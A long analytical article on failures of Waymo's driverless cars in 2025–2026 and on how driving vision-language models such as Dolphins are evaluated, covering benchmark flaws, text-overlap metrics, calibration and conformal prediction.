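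At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

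The software had enough evidence of a school bus to stop and ask. Suppose it put the chance of active signals at 90%, and suppose that agents answer such questions wrongly once in 100 times. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

or one in twelve. That is far too high for driving past children when the alternative is to wait a little longer or ask a second agent. All seven operators that Senator Edward Markey questioned claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the Office of Senator Markey cites the NTSB's investigation as a reason to doubt it.

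### Flooded roads and closed freeways

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo does not explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it.

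As an interim repair, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain the same day. Weather controls and map changes now keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places where flooding is likely. This is a sensible precaution against forecast storms, but it offers much less protection against flooding that weather forecasts don't cover, such as from a burst water main.

In April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software and added remote assistance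 for cars that enter a construction zone. It began returning to freeways on June 25.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, all without collisions. Another Waymo tried to overtake police who were holding back freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. Its recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and a separate recall of the same fleet concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

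The school-bus and June freeway repairs corrected faults that Waymo had identified, but similar incidents followed each repair. Replaying the original events can show that a car no longer makes the same mistake in them. It is weaker evidence of how the car would handle a different arrangement of cones or a bus seen from another angle.

### Four kinds of unforeseen situation

None of these episodes involved anything exotic. The unrecognised ramp signs in Phoenix come closest. Objects that the software can't identify are only one kind of unforeseen situation, though people often imagine the long tail as made up of them.

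The rolling roadblock is better described as a familiar object in an unfamiliar role. Software can easily detect the police cars and still treat them as slow traffic to overtake, when their purpose is to keep everyone behind them. The school buses caused a similar problem. The software treated the bus as a vehicle that needed room to leave, although everyone else on the road understood it as a signal to stop.

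Drivers usually take turns at a dark traffic light, which works well when only one light is out but less well when neighbouring intersections are jammed and police officers are directing traffic at some of them.

The power cut was also a single rare cause that affected many cars at once, as were the Bay Area roadworks that seven cars entered on one day. This kind of failure can overlap with any of the others, because if shared software misinterprets a situation, the error becomes a fleet-wide problem as soon as many cars meet that situation.

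The flood doesn't fit neatly anywhere. The car had detected the danger and responded too weakly.

### What Waymo's language model adds

Each repair added a rule, a priority or a restriction after something had gone wrong. A vision-language model, with its broad knowledge of the world, might interpret a scene correctly before anyone has written a rule for it.

Waymo already has such a model in its driving system. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes two components that process sensor data. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The other is a VLM, trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on Waymo's driving data, that interprets rare or complicated scenes from camera images. Both feed a network that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. In its August 2026 post, Waymo calls the VLM's contributions "hints"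 and says that such models are too slow for real-time control and don't have enough spatial awareness on their own.

There is little published evidence that the hints help. The August post contains no error rate for them and no comparison of driving with and without the VLM. In a 2025 conference talk (AI Engineer, 2025), a Waymo researcher gave Gemini videos of rare scenes, including birds and a fallen scooter rider, and concluded from its correct answers that today's models generalise well to rare events. But a few successful demonstrations are weak evidence of how often a model fails. Waymo (2024) reports that EMMA, a research model based on Gemini, improved its planning performance by 6.7% when it wrote out its reasoning step by step. However, EMMA is a different system from the one in the cars, and an average over a benchmark may not indicate how well a model handles scenes with police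 officers.

The hand-signal recall came about three months after Waymo's post and concerns the same situation Waymo had used to explain the VLM's value. Either the VLM contributed in those encounters and its hints were wrong, late or outweighed by something else, or the system failed to use it where Waymo says it matters most. A fairly direct test would be to replay recorded encounters with officers in closed-loop simulation, with and without the hints, and count how often the car stays stopped when it should.

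For the other episodes, the likely benefit of better scene reasoning depends on where the fault lay.

| Episode | Main fault | Would scene reasoning have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals, December 2025 | Staffing, and the policy of asking for confirmation | Little, since the software recognised the signals and had a rule |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Wrong priority between two goals | Possibly, by recognising that a loading bus isn't trying to leave |
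| School bus, January 12, 2026 | Wrong answer from a remote agent | Probably, as a second opinion on the lights |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Weak response to a detected hazard | Only if the model's warning could make the car stop |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Unrecognised signs | Probably, since reading signs is a strength of these models |
| Bay Area roadworks, May 2026 | Poor recognition, wrong priorities or both | Partly |
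| Rolling roadblock, November 2026 | Misjudged role of the police cars | Probably, if the answer came in time |

A delay in the language model's response matters less when the car has already stopped for a school bus or an unlit traffic light than when it is travelling at freeway speed.

A VLM could also answer some of the questions that cars now send to people. On December 20 that might have shortened the queue considerably, because each car could have used its own copy of the model. But the copies could all misread the same kind of scene, which would give the fleet a new common cause of failure.

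### When stopping is not safe

When a driverless car's software can't determine what to do, the car usually stops and requests help. Stopping protects its passengers and the people in front of it, but it can endanger people farther away, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance that the car is blocking.

A simple comparison shows when waiting is the better choice. Let p be the probability that moving now causes a crash, H the harm of that crash, c the harm done by each minute of blocking the road, and t the number of minutes the car expects to wait. Waiting is better when

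p × H > c × t

On an ordinary day, a reply comes quickly and the blocked lane is a nuisance, so the right-hand side is small and even a slight doubt justifies a stop. The power cut increased t because replies took longer, and c because emergency vehicles needed the roads. Waymo says its policy had worked in smaller outages, but these increases could make it the wrong policy even though the cars drove as before.

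Making the cars more willing to move isn't a general solution. The school-bus software already accounted for the harm of blocking a priority vehicle, and this led cars to drive past the stop arms. The fleet needed to move out of the way of emergency vehicles in San Francisco but stay stopped for school buses in Austin. A system has to identify the other vehicle's purpose to distinguish these cases, and scene reasoning could help substantially with that.

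Long blockages also happen without a disaster. In May 2026 a driver filmed two Waymos sitting through ten green lights, and Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that the blockage lasted 50 minutes. In July, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes that manufacturers demonstrate what their cars do when emergency directions conflict with ordinary rules and when the system's confidence drops. It also proposes that regulators know exactly what a remote helper may authorise.

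Those demonstrations would have to include many cars at once and the staff who respond to them. A test of one car at one dark light would have found no problem, because early in the power cut Waymo's cars treated the dark lights as four-way stops and continued their trips.

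## Dolphins: a conversational driving assistant of 2023 and its evidence

Dolphins is a VLM that takes in a driving video and answers questions about it. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) present it as a "conversational driving assistant" with a comprehensive understanding of "complex and long-tailed open-world driving scenarios". A car would need that ability to interpret a rolling roadblock correctly the first time it encountered one. Dolphins acts as an adviser that writes descriptions, predictions and plans, and Ma and colleagues intend it to complement the driving software.

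### From photographs to driving videos

Ma and colleagues started from OpenFlamingo, an open reimplementation of DeepMind's Flamingo model. OpenFlamingo joins a vision encoder to a language model and accepts pictures and text mixed in one prompt, so a user can show it a few worked examples before asking a question. It couldn't take video, so they added learned values that mark the order of the frames. They kept the vision encoder and the language model frozen, and trained a small add-on to the language model and the connections between the two models.

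The first stage of training used general photographs because driving videos with detailed questions and answers were scarce. It was meant to teach the model to tie its reasoning to particular objects, which Ma and colleagues call grounded chain of thought. For each question about a photograph, ChatGPT wrote an answer that first described the picture, then located the object in question, and finally reasoned to a conclusion. It wrote these answers without access to the photographs, using captions, the coordinates of labelled objects and the correct answer. This stage had about 10,700 examples, of which 9,645 had answers of this kind.

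The second stage used BDD-X, a collection of about 7,000 driving videos whose labels describe what the car does and why, such as "the car stops" and "because the traffic light is red". Ma and colleagues made four tasks from it:

- describe what the car is doing
- explain why
- predict the car's speed and turning angle one second ahead, given its earlier ones
- discuss the scene at length, including traffic rules, risks and precautions

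The labels supplied 21,000 examples for the first three tasks. ChatGPT wrote the other 11,000 by expanding the short labels into long answers. This is an easy way to get fluent text, but a label about a red light contains nothing about a wet road or a waiting cyclist. If ChatGPT added such details, Dolphins may have learned to mention things that the video doesn't show.

Each training example also came with up to three similar ones, to teach the model to adapt from examples in its prompt. The software found them by comparing text, including the text of the correct answer, which a car on the road wouldn't have.

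Little of this training concerned rare events. According to *ADAPT* (2023), which also used BDD-X, each video in the dataset contains one to five behaviours such as accelerating, turning right or merging. Any understanding of rare events would therefore have to come mainly from the general knowledge in the models that Ma and colleagues started with, which is possible but needs testing.

### Twenty-four demonstrations and one measurement

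Ma and colleagues promise "quantitative metrics" as well as demonstrations. Their preprint has 24 figures of demonstrations, but the only measurement of Dolphins' performance is its response time.

| Ability | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describing scenes and behaviour | 7 figures, including a tunnel, snow, rain and a police car | Mostly correct, with invented details marked in two |
| Predicting and planning | 8 figures | Plausible short-term predictions and plans |
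| Adapting from examples in the prompt | 2 figures | Answers to new kinds of question |
| Conversation | 3 figures | Fluent answers over several turns |
| Correcting errors by "reflection" | 4 figures | A revised answer after feedback |
| Speed | Questions from DriveLM, a driving dataset | 1.34 seconds on average on an Nvidia A100 chip |

Ma and colleagues give no error rate for the demonstrations and no scores for a competing model, although they write that Dolphins converses better than other driving VLMs. They ran Dolphins on DriveLM, which has reference answers, but report only how long it took. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers almost 19 metres in that time.

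The Dolphins paper's example of a long-tail scene is a ball that bounces into the road with a child running after it, but no such scene appears among the demonstrations. In the clip closest to the case of the officer at the intersection, Dolphins recognises a police officer and a police car with its emergency lights on, but recognition is only the first step in obeying an officer.

Two of the demonstrations are hard to reconcile. In one, Ma and colleagues credit Dolphins with inferring the time of day from a video shot in a tunnel. In another, Dolphins learns from examples in the prompt that it can't infer the time of day from the light in a tunnel.

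"Reflection" also depends on feedback that a car seldom has. In one clip, Dolphins predicted that a car with a flashing right tail light would drive straight, and changed its answer after a person supplied the rule about flashing lights. In the other three clips, the feedback was what the human driver had done. These clips show that Dolphins can use a correction, but not that it can detect its own mistakes. In two of them, the correction also made its plan less cautious. A passenger in a hurry could give the same kind of feedback and be wrong, and Ma and colleagues report no test of that.

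Demonstrations prove that a model can sometimes do a task, which was worth knowing in 2023. But if a model answers wrongly half the time, its developers can try 48 clips and fill 24 figures with successes. Ma and colleagues may have been much less selective, since they included two hallucinations and marked them as such, but they don't explain how they chose the clips.

### What would support the long-tail claim

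A fair test would start with rare scenes that differ from the model's training data and were gathered before anyone saw its answers. Even if the 24 figures had been a random sample with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3/24, or one in eight. Supporting a rate below 1% would take about 300 scenes without an error. Suitable scenes are hard to find. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises existing driving datasets as too homogeneous to test difficult corner cases.

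The error rate should also separate harmful mistakes from trivial ones, and a closed-loop test should show what happens when a car follows the advice. The preprint provides none of this evidence.

Other researchers later ran the closed-loop test. In *Bench2ADVLM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) connected Dolphins to a simulator through a second, general-purpose model, which turned Dolphins' text into steering, throttle and brake commands. They used two such translating models, each in two modes, on 220 routes. Depending on the model and mode, the car completed between 6 and 22 routes without a violation (2.73% to 10.00%). OmniDrive, the best of the four driving VLMs they tested, reached only 12.99%.

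These figures measure Dolphins and its translator model together. Changing only the translator and its mode changed Dolphins' result by a factor of almost four, so much of the failure may lie in the translation. Coarse wording also matters. When Zhang and colleagues let DriveLM, another of the models, add a speed to commands such as "keep going straight", its success rate rose from 9.09% to 12.52%. The results are therefore strong evidence that Dolphins' text was not enough to drive a car, but weaker evidence about how well Dolphins understood the scenes.

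Zhang and colleagues also built 220 more dangerous scenarios, partly by asking each model what mattered in a scene. Dolphins' success rate, which was already low, fell to between 1.99% and 7.91%. This method is good at finding dangers that a model notices and handles badly, but it is less likely to include dangers that the model overlooks.

In tests on small robot cars, Dolphins' average completion rates were 34% and 30%, against 82% and 86% for OmniDrive. The cars only had to follow a lane, which is among the most routine driving tasks and far from the rare situations in the long tail.

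### How a dangerous answer can score higher than a harmless one

The version of Ma and colleagues' Dolphins paper published at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024 keeps the long-tail claim in its abstract. It also cites BLEU and CIDEr, the usual metrics for driving answers at the time. High scores on these metrics could not have established the claim, because both measure how much a model's wording overlaps with a reference answer.

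BLEU-4 counts the runs of one, two, three and four words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference. If pₙ is the share of n-word runs that match, then

BLEU-4 = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B reduces the score of answers that are too short. It equals 1 when the two texts have the same length.

Suppose the reference is "The traffic lights are showing red". Each of these answers changes one word:

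| Answer | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traffic lights are showing green | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.76 |
| The traffic lights are displaying red | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.54 |

The answer that could send a car through a red light scores far higher than the correct one. Changing a word at the end of a sentence breaks fewer runs of words than changing one nearer the middle, because it affects only the runs that finish there. The formula does not account for what the words mean or what a car would do next. Swapping "red" and "green" between the reference and the first answer would leave the score at 0.76, although the mistake would then cause only a needless stop.

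CIDEr gives less weight to phrases that are common across a dataset, but it has the same weakness. In an example from *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the reference answer is that the lights are green and the model's answer is that they are red. The wrong answer gets a CIDEr score of 329.36, not far below the average of 361.77 for people's answers. In another example, the reference answer is "None" and the model's correct answer, that no cars are driving in its direction, scores 0.11.

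A developer can use BLEU and CIDEr scores to tell a poor model from a much better one, on average and on ordinary questions. Marcu and colleagues had people rate answers from 15 models and two groups of humans. The rank correlation with those ratings, where 1 means identical order, was 0.835 for BLEU and 0.853 for CIDEr.

Even the averages can mislead. Marcu and colleagues trained a language model on their dataset without images, and it outscored GPT-4V, which was given the video, on BLEU (10.1 to 6.3) and CIDEr (51.0 to 42.8). But by their measure of truthfulness, GPT-4V was right 59.6% of the time and the text-only model 38.8%. The text-only model had probably learned how the reference answers were phrased. Tests with missing images expose this problem more directly.

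The measure of truthfulness is Lingo-Judge, a small model that Marcu and colleagues trained to compare an answer with a human's. It gave the red-for-green answer a 5% chance of being correct. Lingo-Judge is clearly better than word overlap, but it still counts every wrong answer equally, whether the error concerns the colour of a parked van or a pedestrian in the road.

Text scores may also rank models differently from driving tests. *MiniDrive* (2024) reports a higher BLEU-4 score for DriveLM's model than for the smaller EM-VLM4AD (53.09 against 45.36), but a lower CIDEr score. On Zhang and colleagues' two robot cars, DriveLM's completion rates were 46% and 42%, while EM-VLM4AD's was 60% on both. BLEU-4 and the driving tests therefore rank these models in opposite orders, though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

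Researchers have kept using these scores, even in research on hazards. *INSIGHT* (2025), which covers hazard detection and edge cases, evaluates its model's text with BLEU-4 and ROUGE, a similar score. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports both BLEU and CIDEr.

### LINGO-1, LINGO-2 and what followed

Wayve, a self-driving company in London, was working on the same idea and launched LINGO-1 in September 2023. Ma and colleagues took most of the questions for their conversation demonstrations from LINGO-1. Fortune (2023) describes it as a way for users to follow the reasoning behind the car's actions. But Wayve's *Robot car talk* calls it an "open-loop driving commentator", and The Decoder reports that connecting it to the system that drove the car was still an unsolved problem. Its explanation of why the car braked was therefore an interpretation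 of the scene, which could be sensible without giving the actual cause.

*LingoQA*, which Wayve's researchers released in the same month as Dolphins, does report measurements. Its test has 500 questions about 100 short clips kept out of training. Wayve's own model answered 60.8% truthfully and people 96.6%. The researchers did not select the clips for rarity, so the results are weak evidence about performance in rare situations, but they include an error rate and a human comparison, which the Dolphins preprint lacks.

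LINGO-2 followed in April 2024 and used one model for both the driving and the commentary. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* says the LINGO models can narrate their driving and answer questions on the move. Using one model makes it more plausible that the commentary reflects the driving decisions, but doesn't guarantee it. Scale doesn't remove invented details either. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that "we can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away".

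Later research has mostly moved from conversational models to models that control the vehicle. *LMDrive* (2024) was an early language-guided driving model with closed-loop tests, and Nvidia, where three of the five Dolphins authors worked, has since built the vision-language-action model Alpamayo. Other researchers now use Dolphins as a baseline in their tests.

Some recent systems also use much less language. *BLUE* (2026) adds a small gate to SimLingo, a driving model that can take instructions and comment on its actions. The gate controls when the model generates text, and usually keeps it off. In closed-loop tests, the combined system drove better and responded faster than SimLingo alone, so constant commentary seems to have hurt performance on ordinary roads. In rare situations, the result depends on whether the gate turns language on for a scene unlike any it was trained on.

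## DriveBench: testing whether answers depend on what the camera sees

A simple way to check whether a VLM's answers depend on what the camera image shows is to ask the same questions again without the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, did this with 12 models, including GPT-4o, Dolphins and DriveLM's model. Their benchmark, DriveBench, tests this dependence, which is called visual grounding.

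### The same questions in 17 settings

DriveBench has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs, but all come from 200 moments in the DriveLM dataset. Each moment has pictures from six cameras, and each picture comes in 16 versions, one clean and 15 corrupted. Image-processing software produces the corruptions, which imitate bad weather and light, a wet or blocked lens, camera faults, motion blur and transmission errors. In a further setting, the images are black, so the model has only the text of the question.

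The questions cover what other road users are doing, where they will go, what the car should do and how the car is about to move. Some are multiple-choice. The table shows accuracy on 200 questions about whether another road user is turning left, going ahead or turning right. The middle column shows average accuracy across the 15 corruptions.

| | Clean images | Corrupted images | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
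| People | 93.3% | 60.9% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 56.7% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| InternVL2 | 56.5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 48.6% | 17.5% |
| DriveLM | 40.0% | 38.8% | 23.0% |
| Dolphins | 7.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% |

People scored 93.3% on clean images, much better than any model, and lost about a third of their accuracy on corrupted ones. They answered only 15 questions in each setting, so 93.3% means 14 correct answers, and their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to nearly 100%. In fog they got 5 out of 15, which is what guessing would produce. GPT-4o scored 61% in fog and 59.5% with no image, so most of its correct answers probably didn't come from the picture.

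Six of the 12 models lost no more than 2.5 percentage points of accuracy without images, and the other six lost between 17 and 37. Xie and colleagues' general conclusion that VLMs perform comparably without visual input therefore holds for only half of the models on these questions. InternVL2 and Phi-3 fell below the 33% expected from guessing, possibly because they declined to choose an option. Declining is the right response to a black picture, but an accuracy score counts it as a mistake, so a large drop isn't necessarily bad.

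### Why always answering "going straight" scores well

A model can answer without an image partly because the question contains clues. DriveBench's questions name the camera and give the object's position in the picture, and a vehicle near the centre of the front view is probably going ahead. It helps even more that some answers are much more common than others. In the DriveLM data, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own behaviour are "going straight", so a program that always gives this answer scores 78.6% on those questions without a camera.

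Suppose a competing model does look at the road. It recognises going straight 80% of the time and the other manoeuvres 70% of the time. Its accuracy on the same data is

0.786 × 0.80 + 0.214 × 0.70 ≈ 0.779

so it loses to the program that sees nothing. If the test instead has four answers that are each correct equally often, the constant answer scores 25% and the competing model scores

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.725

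The balanced test ranks the two systems correctly, although neither has changed. Unbalanced data also harms training, because a model can reduce its errors by memorising the most common answer.

Xie and colleagues therefore chose their 200 moments to make the answers more balanced. On the four-option questions about the car's own behaviour, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with clean images and 24.0% without any, both about the same as guessing. Phi-3.5 did better without images (40.0%) than with them (36.5%).

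The questions about other road users still seem unbalanced. Both LLaVA-1.5 models scored exactly 50% in all 17 settings, probably because they always answered "going ahead". If so, GPT-4o's 59% is only nine points better than a constant answer. That score may also overstate GPT-4o's ability, because Xie and colleagues preferred questions it could answer, which they took as a sign that the picture contained enough information.

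Models don't all have the same default. In *DriveAction* (2025), GPT-4.1 generally chose to stop and wait at traffic lights when it had no visual or language information about the scene. That default is safer than "going ahead" at most intersections, but it would also score well on a dataset where most lights are red.

Bad questions can also make a model look worse than it is. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) notes that many reference answers in existing driving tests cannot be inferred from the visual input alone. For example, a single frame may not show whether a car has started to turn.

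### A language model as the judge

For questions without a list of options, Xie and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to grade each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's planning answers scored 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with corrupted images and 73.2 with no images. The scores differ so little partly because GPT-3.5 compared the answers with a reference and a short description of the object, but wasn't given the image.

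In one example, the question was about an object behind and to the left of the car, and the correct action was to keep the same speed. With a clean image, the larger Qwen2-VL mistook the object for a stop sign, recommended stopping and scored 43. Without an image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, recommended slowing down or stopping, and scored 77. The judge gave the second answer 30 of the 40 points for accuracy, although it was just as wrong as the first.

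GPT-3.5 graded more strictly when it had more information. It gave another answer 86 when it had only the reference answer and a marking scheme, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well. A language model's grades can therefore measure how reasonable an answer sounds unless the model knows what was on the road.

### Recognising a bad picture

A model could still be useful in fog if it warned that it couldn't see. Xie and colleagues found that models mentioned image corruption mainly when it was named in the question. Naming it lowered LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points on average, and the model more often answered that the image was too poor to judge. This is weak evidence that the model recognised the corruption, because it may have been repeating a hint from the question.

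Asking models to identify the corruption is a better test. The smaller Qwen2-VL identified weather and lighting problems 76.7% of the time, and the smaller LLaVA-1.5 69.7% of the time. Yet LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" whatever the picture showed, so its ability to recognise bad images had no effect on its answers.

Developers can improve this ability without solving the larger problem. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition based partly on DriveBench. In the final phase, the winning team identified the corruption correctly every time but answered only 53% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly.

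### Do newer models look at the road?

DriveBench's models date from 2024 or earlier, and VLMs have improved a great deal since. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on 1,126 difficult road images. The models had to draw a box around each object, which is almost impossible to do well by guessing from the question.

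Gemini 3 found more of the objects than either of two specialised detectors, YOLOv5 and the more recent RT-DETRv4, when a box had to overlap the true one by at least half to count as correct. RT-DETRv4 was slightly better when boxes had to be positioned more precisely. The specialised detectors also did better on images with artificial corruptions. Zhou and colleagues helped the VLMs by drawing rulers along the edges of the images, but the results are still strong evidence that the best recent models use the image.

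*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open models and found that they still relied heavily on language patterns and made confident decisions without an image. They also changed their answers too little when the weather in the scene changed. A model can use the image well to locate a pedestrian and still rely on language patterns when asked whether the car should stop.

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*: Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, LLaVA-OneVision, DriveFusionQA and Alpamayo 1.5. All have 10 billion parameters or fewer, because larger models may be too slow or expensive for a car. The researchers used four sets of questions and added glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens.

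| Questions | Accuracy with clean images, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| French driving theory tests | 45.5–55.8% |
| Objects, counts and relations in nuScenes scenes | 35.3–50.0% |
| Distances and directions | 8.9–18.1% |
| Three-dimensional layout (50 questions) | 20.0–42.0% |

Glare reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy on the nuScenes questions from 42.1% to 29.5%, so the model must have been using the images. On the driving theory questions, corrupting the images changed accuracy by no more than about two points for any model. These questions also test knowledge of traffic rules, which doesn't depend on the image.

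Mammen and colleagues then tried a fix called Visual Evidence Augmentation. It uses the model's attention, the weights that control how much each part of the input affects the answer, to emphasise the relevant parts of the picture. With clean images, it raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 7.4 points on the theory tests and 8.0 on the nuScenes questions, but reduced it by 4.1 on distances and directions. LLaVA-OneVision lost 4.0 points on the nuScenes questions. The method usually added less than a second, but took about three seconds for one combination of model and questions, which is too long for a moving car.

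### Invented and missed objects

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish inventing a pedestrian from missing one. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) counted both errors in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*. They asked three VLMs to list the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime images from Boston, and compared the lists with labels made by people.

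| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely correct lists | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Invented objects | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Missed objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |

GPT-4o missed about 14 objects for each one it invented. GPT-4.5-preview missed fewer but invented more. Which model is safer depends on how the car uses the list of objects. An invented pedestrian may cause needless braking, while a missed one may cause a collision if no other sensor detects the person. Like Lingo-Judge, the counts don't reflect how serious each error is. The models were also instructed to leave out anything that wasn't clearly visible, which probably increased the number of missed objects.

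The 2026 study tested GPT-4o, released in 2024, and GPT-4.5-preview, released in early 2025, so its rates are out of date for the best current models. The images were also easy, with no night scenes or bad weather.

A car on the road has no human labels to check answers against, so Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tried having language models do the checking. LLaVA listed the objects in each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the other four lists supported the first. The check accepted 62 of the 1,000 answers, and 57 of those 62 were correct. It also rejected 633 correct answers. In total, then, 690 of LLaVA's answers were correct, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.8% in the table unless the two experiments define "correct" differently.

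More fundamentally, repetition exposes only errors that vary from one run to the next. If a model mistakes the same shadow for a pedestrian all five times, the method misses the error. The average response time of six seconds also makes the method too slow for decisions while driving.

### Calibration

Another option is to use the model's stated confidence, provided that it is well calibrated. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort N answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

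ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 95% confident in 60 answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 60% confident in the other 40, of which 22 (55%) are right. Then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

On average, confidence and accuracy differ by 11 percentage points.

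Mammen and colleagues measured much larger calibration errors. Qwen3.5's ECE on the nuScenes questions was 49.5 points with clean images and 63.4 with glare. If the model was overconfident in every confidence group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 92% with clean images and 93% with glare. Glare would then have reduced its correct answers by almost a third without lowering its average confidence.

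A model can also have a low ECE and still be badly overconfident in rare scenes. If 1% of scenes are unusual, and the model is 95% confident in them but right only 40% of the time, those scenes add just 0.01 × 0.55, or about half a percentage point, to the ECE.

### Declining to answer

In selective answering, the model doesn't answer when its confidence is below a chosen level. If the model in the invented example answers every question, 30% of its answers are wrong. If it answers only when it is at least 90% confident, it leaves 40 of the 100 questions unanswered and gets 12 of the other 60 wrong, which lowers the error rate to 20%.

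The benefit depends on whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold.

Mammen and colleagues tested this separation with an uncertainty score that accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer. They measured how often a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 50% is chance. On the theory tests with clean images, the five models scored between 49.0% and 56.6%. DriveFusionQA had the lowest calibration error of the five but the worst separation. Using this score to decide which of its answers to withhold would have left its error rate at about one in two. The nuScenes results were better, at up to 67%, but still far from reliable.

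Abstaining also leaves the car without an answer. It can rely on its other software, slow down or ask a person, but each option has drawbacks. If a fog bank made every model in a fleet abstain at once, requests for help could pile up as they did in the San Francisco power cut.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

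Engineers start with n calibration questions, which have known answers and played no part in training. For each one they calculate a score:

s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the correct answer)

They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold q. Here α is the error rate they are willing to accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the system keeps every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q.

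With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.8, the system keeps answers with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose the model interprets an officer's gesture and assigns probabilities of 0.55 to "stop", 0.35 to "go" and 0.10 to "no signal". The set then contains both "stop" and "go", so the car should wait. If the model instead assigns 0.93 to "stop", the set contains only "stop".

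The guarantee holds if the new question comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct answer.

The long tail breaks the assumption behind this argument, which is that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Suppose 99% of calibration scenes are ordinary and the sets contain the right answer in 90.6% of them, but in only 40% of the rare scenes. The overall rate is

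0.99 × 0.906 + 0.01 × 0.40 ≈ 0.901

so the 90% guarantee holds on average. But if the car consults the model only in rare scenes, the sets will contain the right answer just 40% of the time. Engineers can calibrate separately for known kinds of scene, such as officers at intersections, if they collect enough examples of each. They can't do this for a kind of scene that nobody has recorded.

Low error rates also require a lot of data. With n calibration questions, the smallest α that gives a usable threshold is 1/(n + 1), so an error rate of one in 100,000 requires 99,999 questions. Successive frames from one drive don't count as separate questions, because they show nearly the same scene.

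### What a question-and-answer test can support

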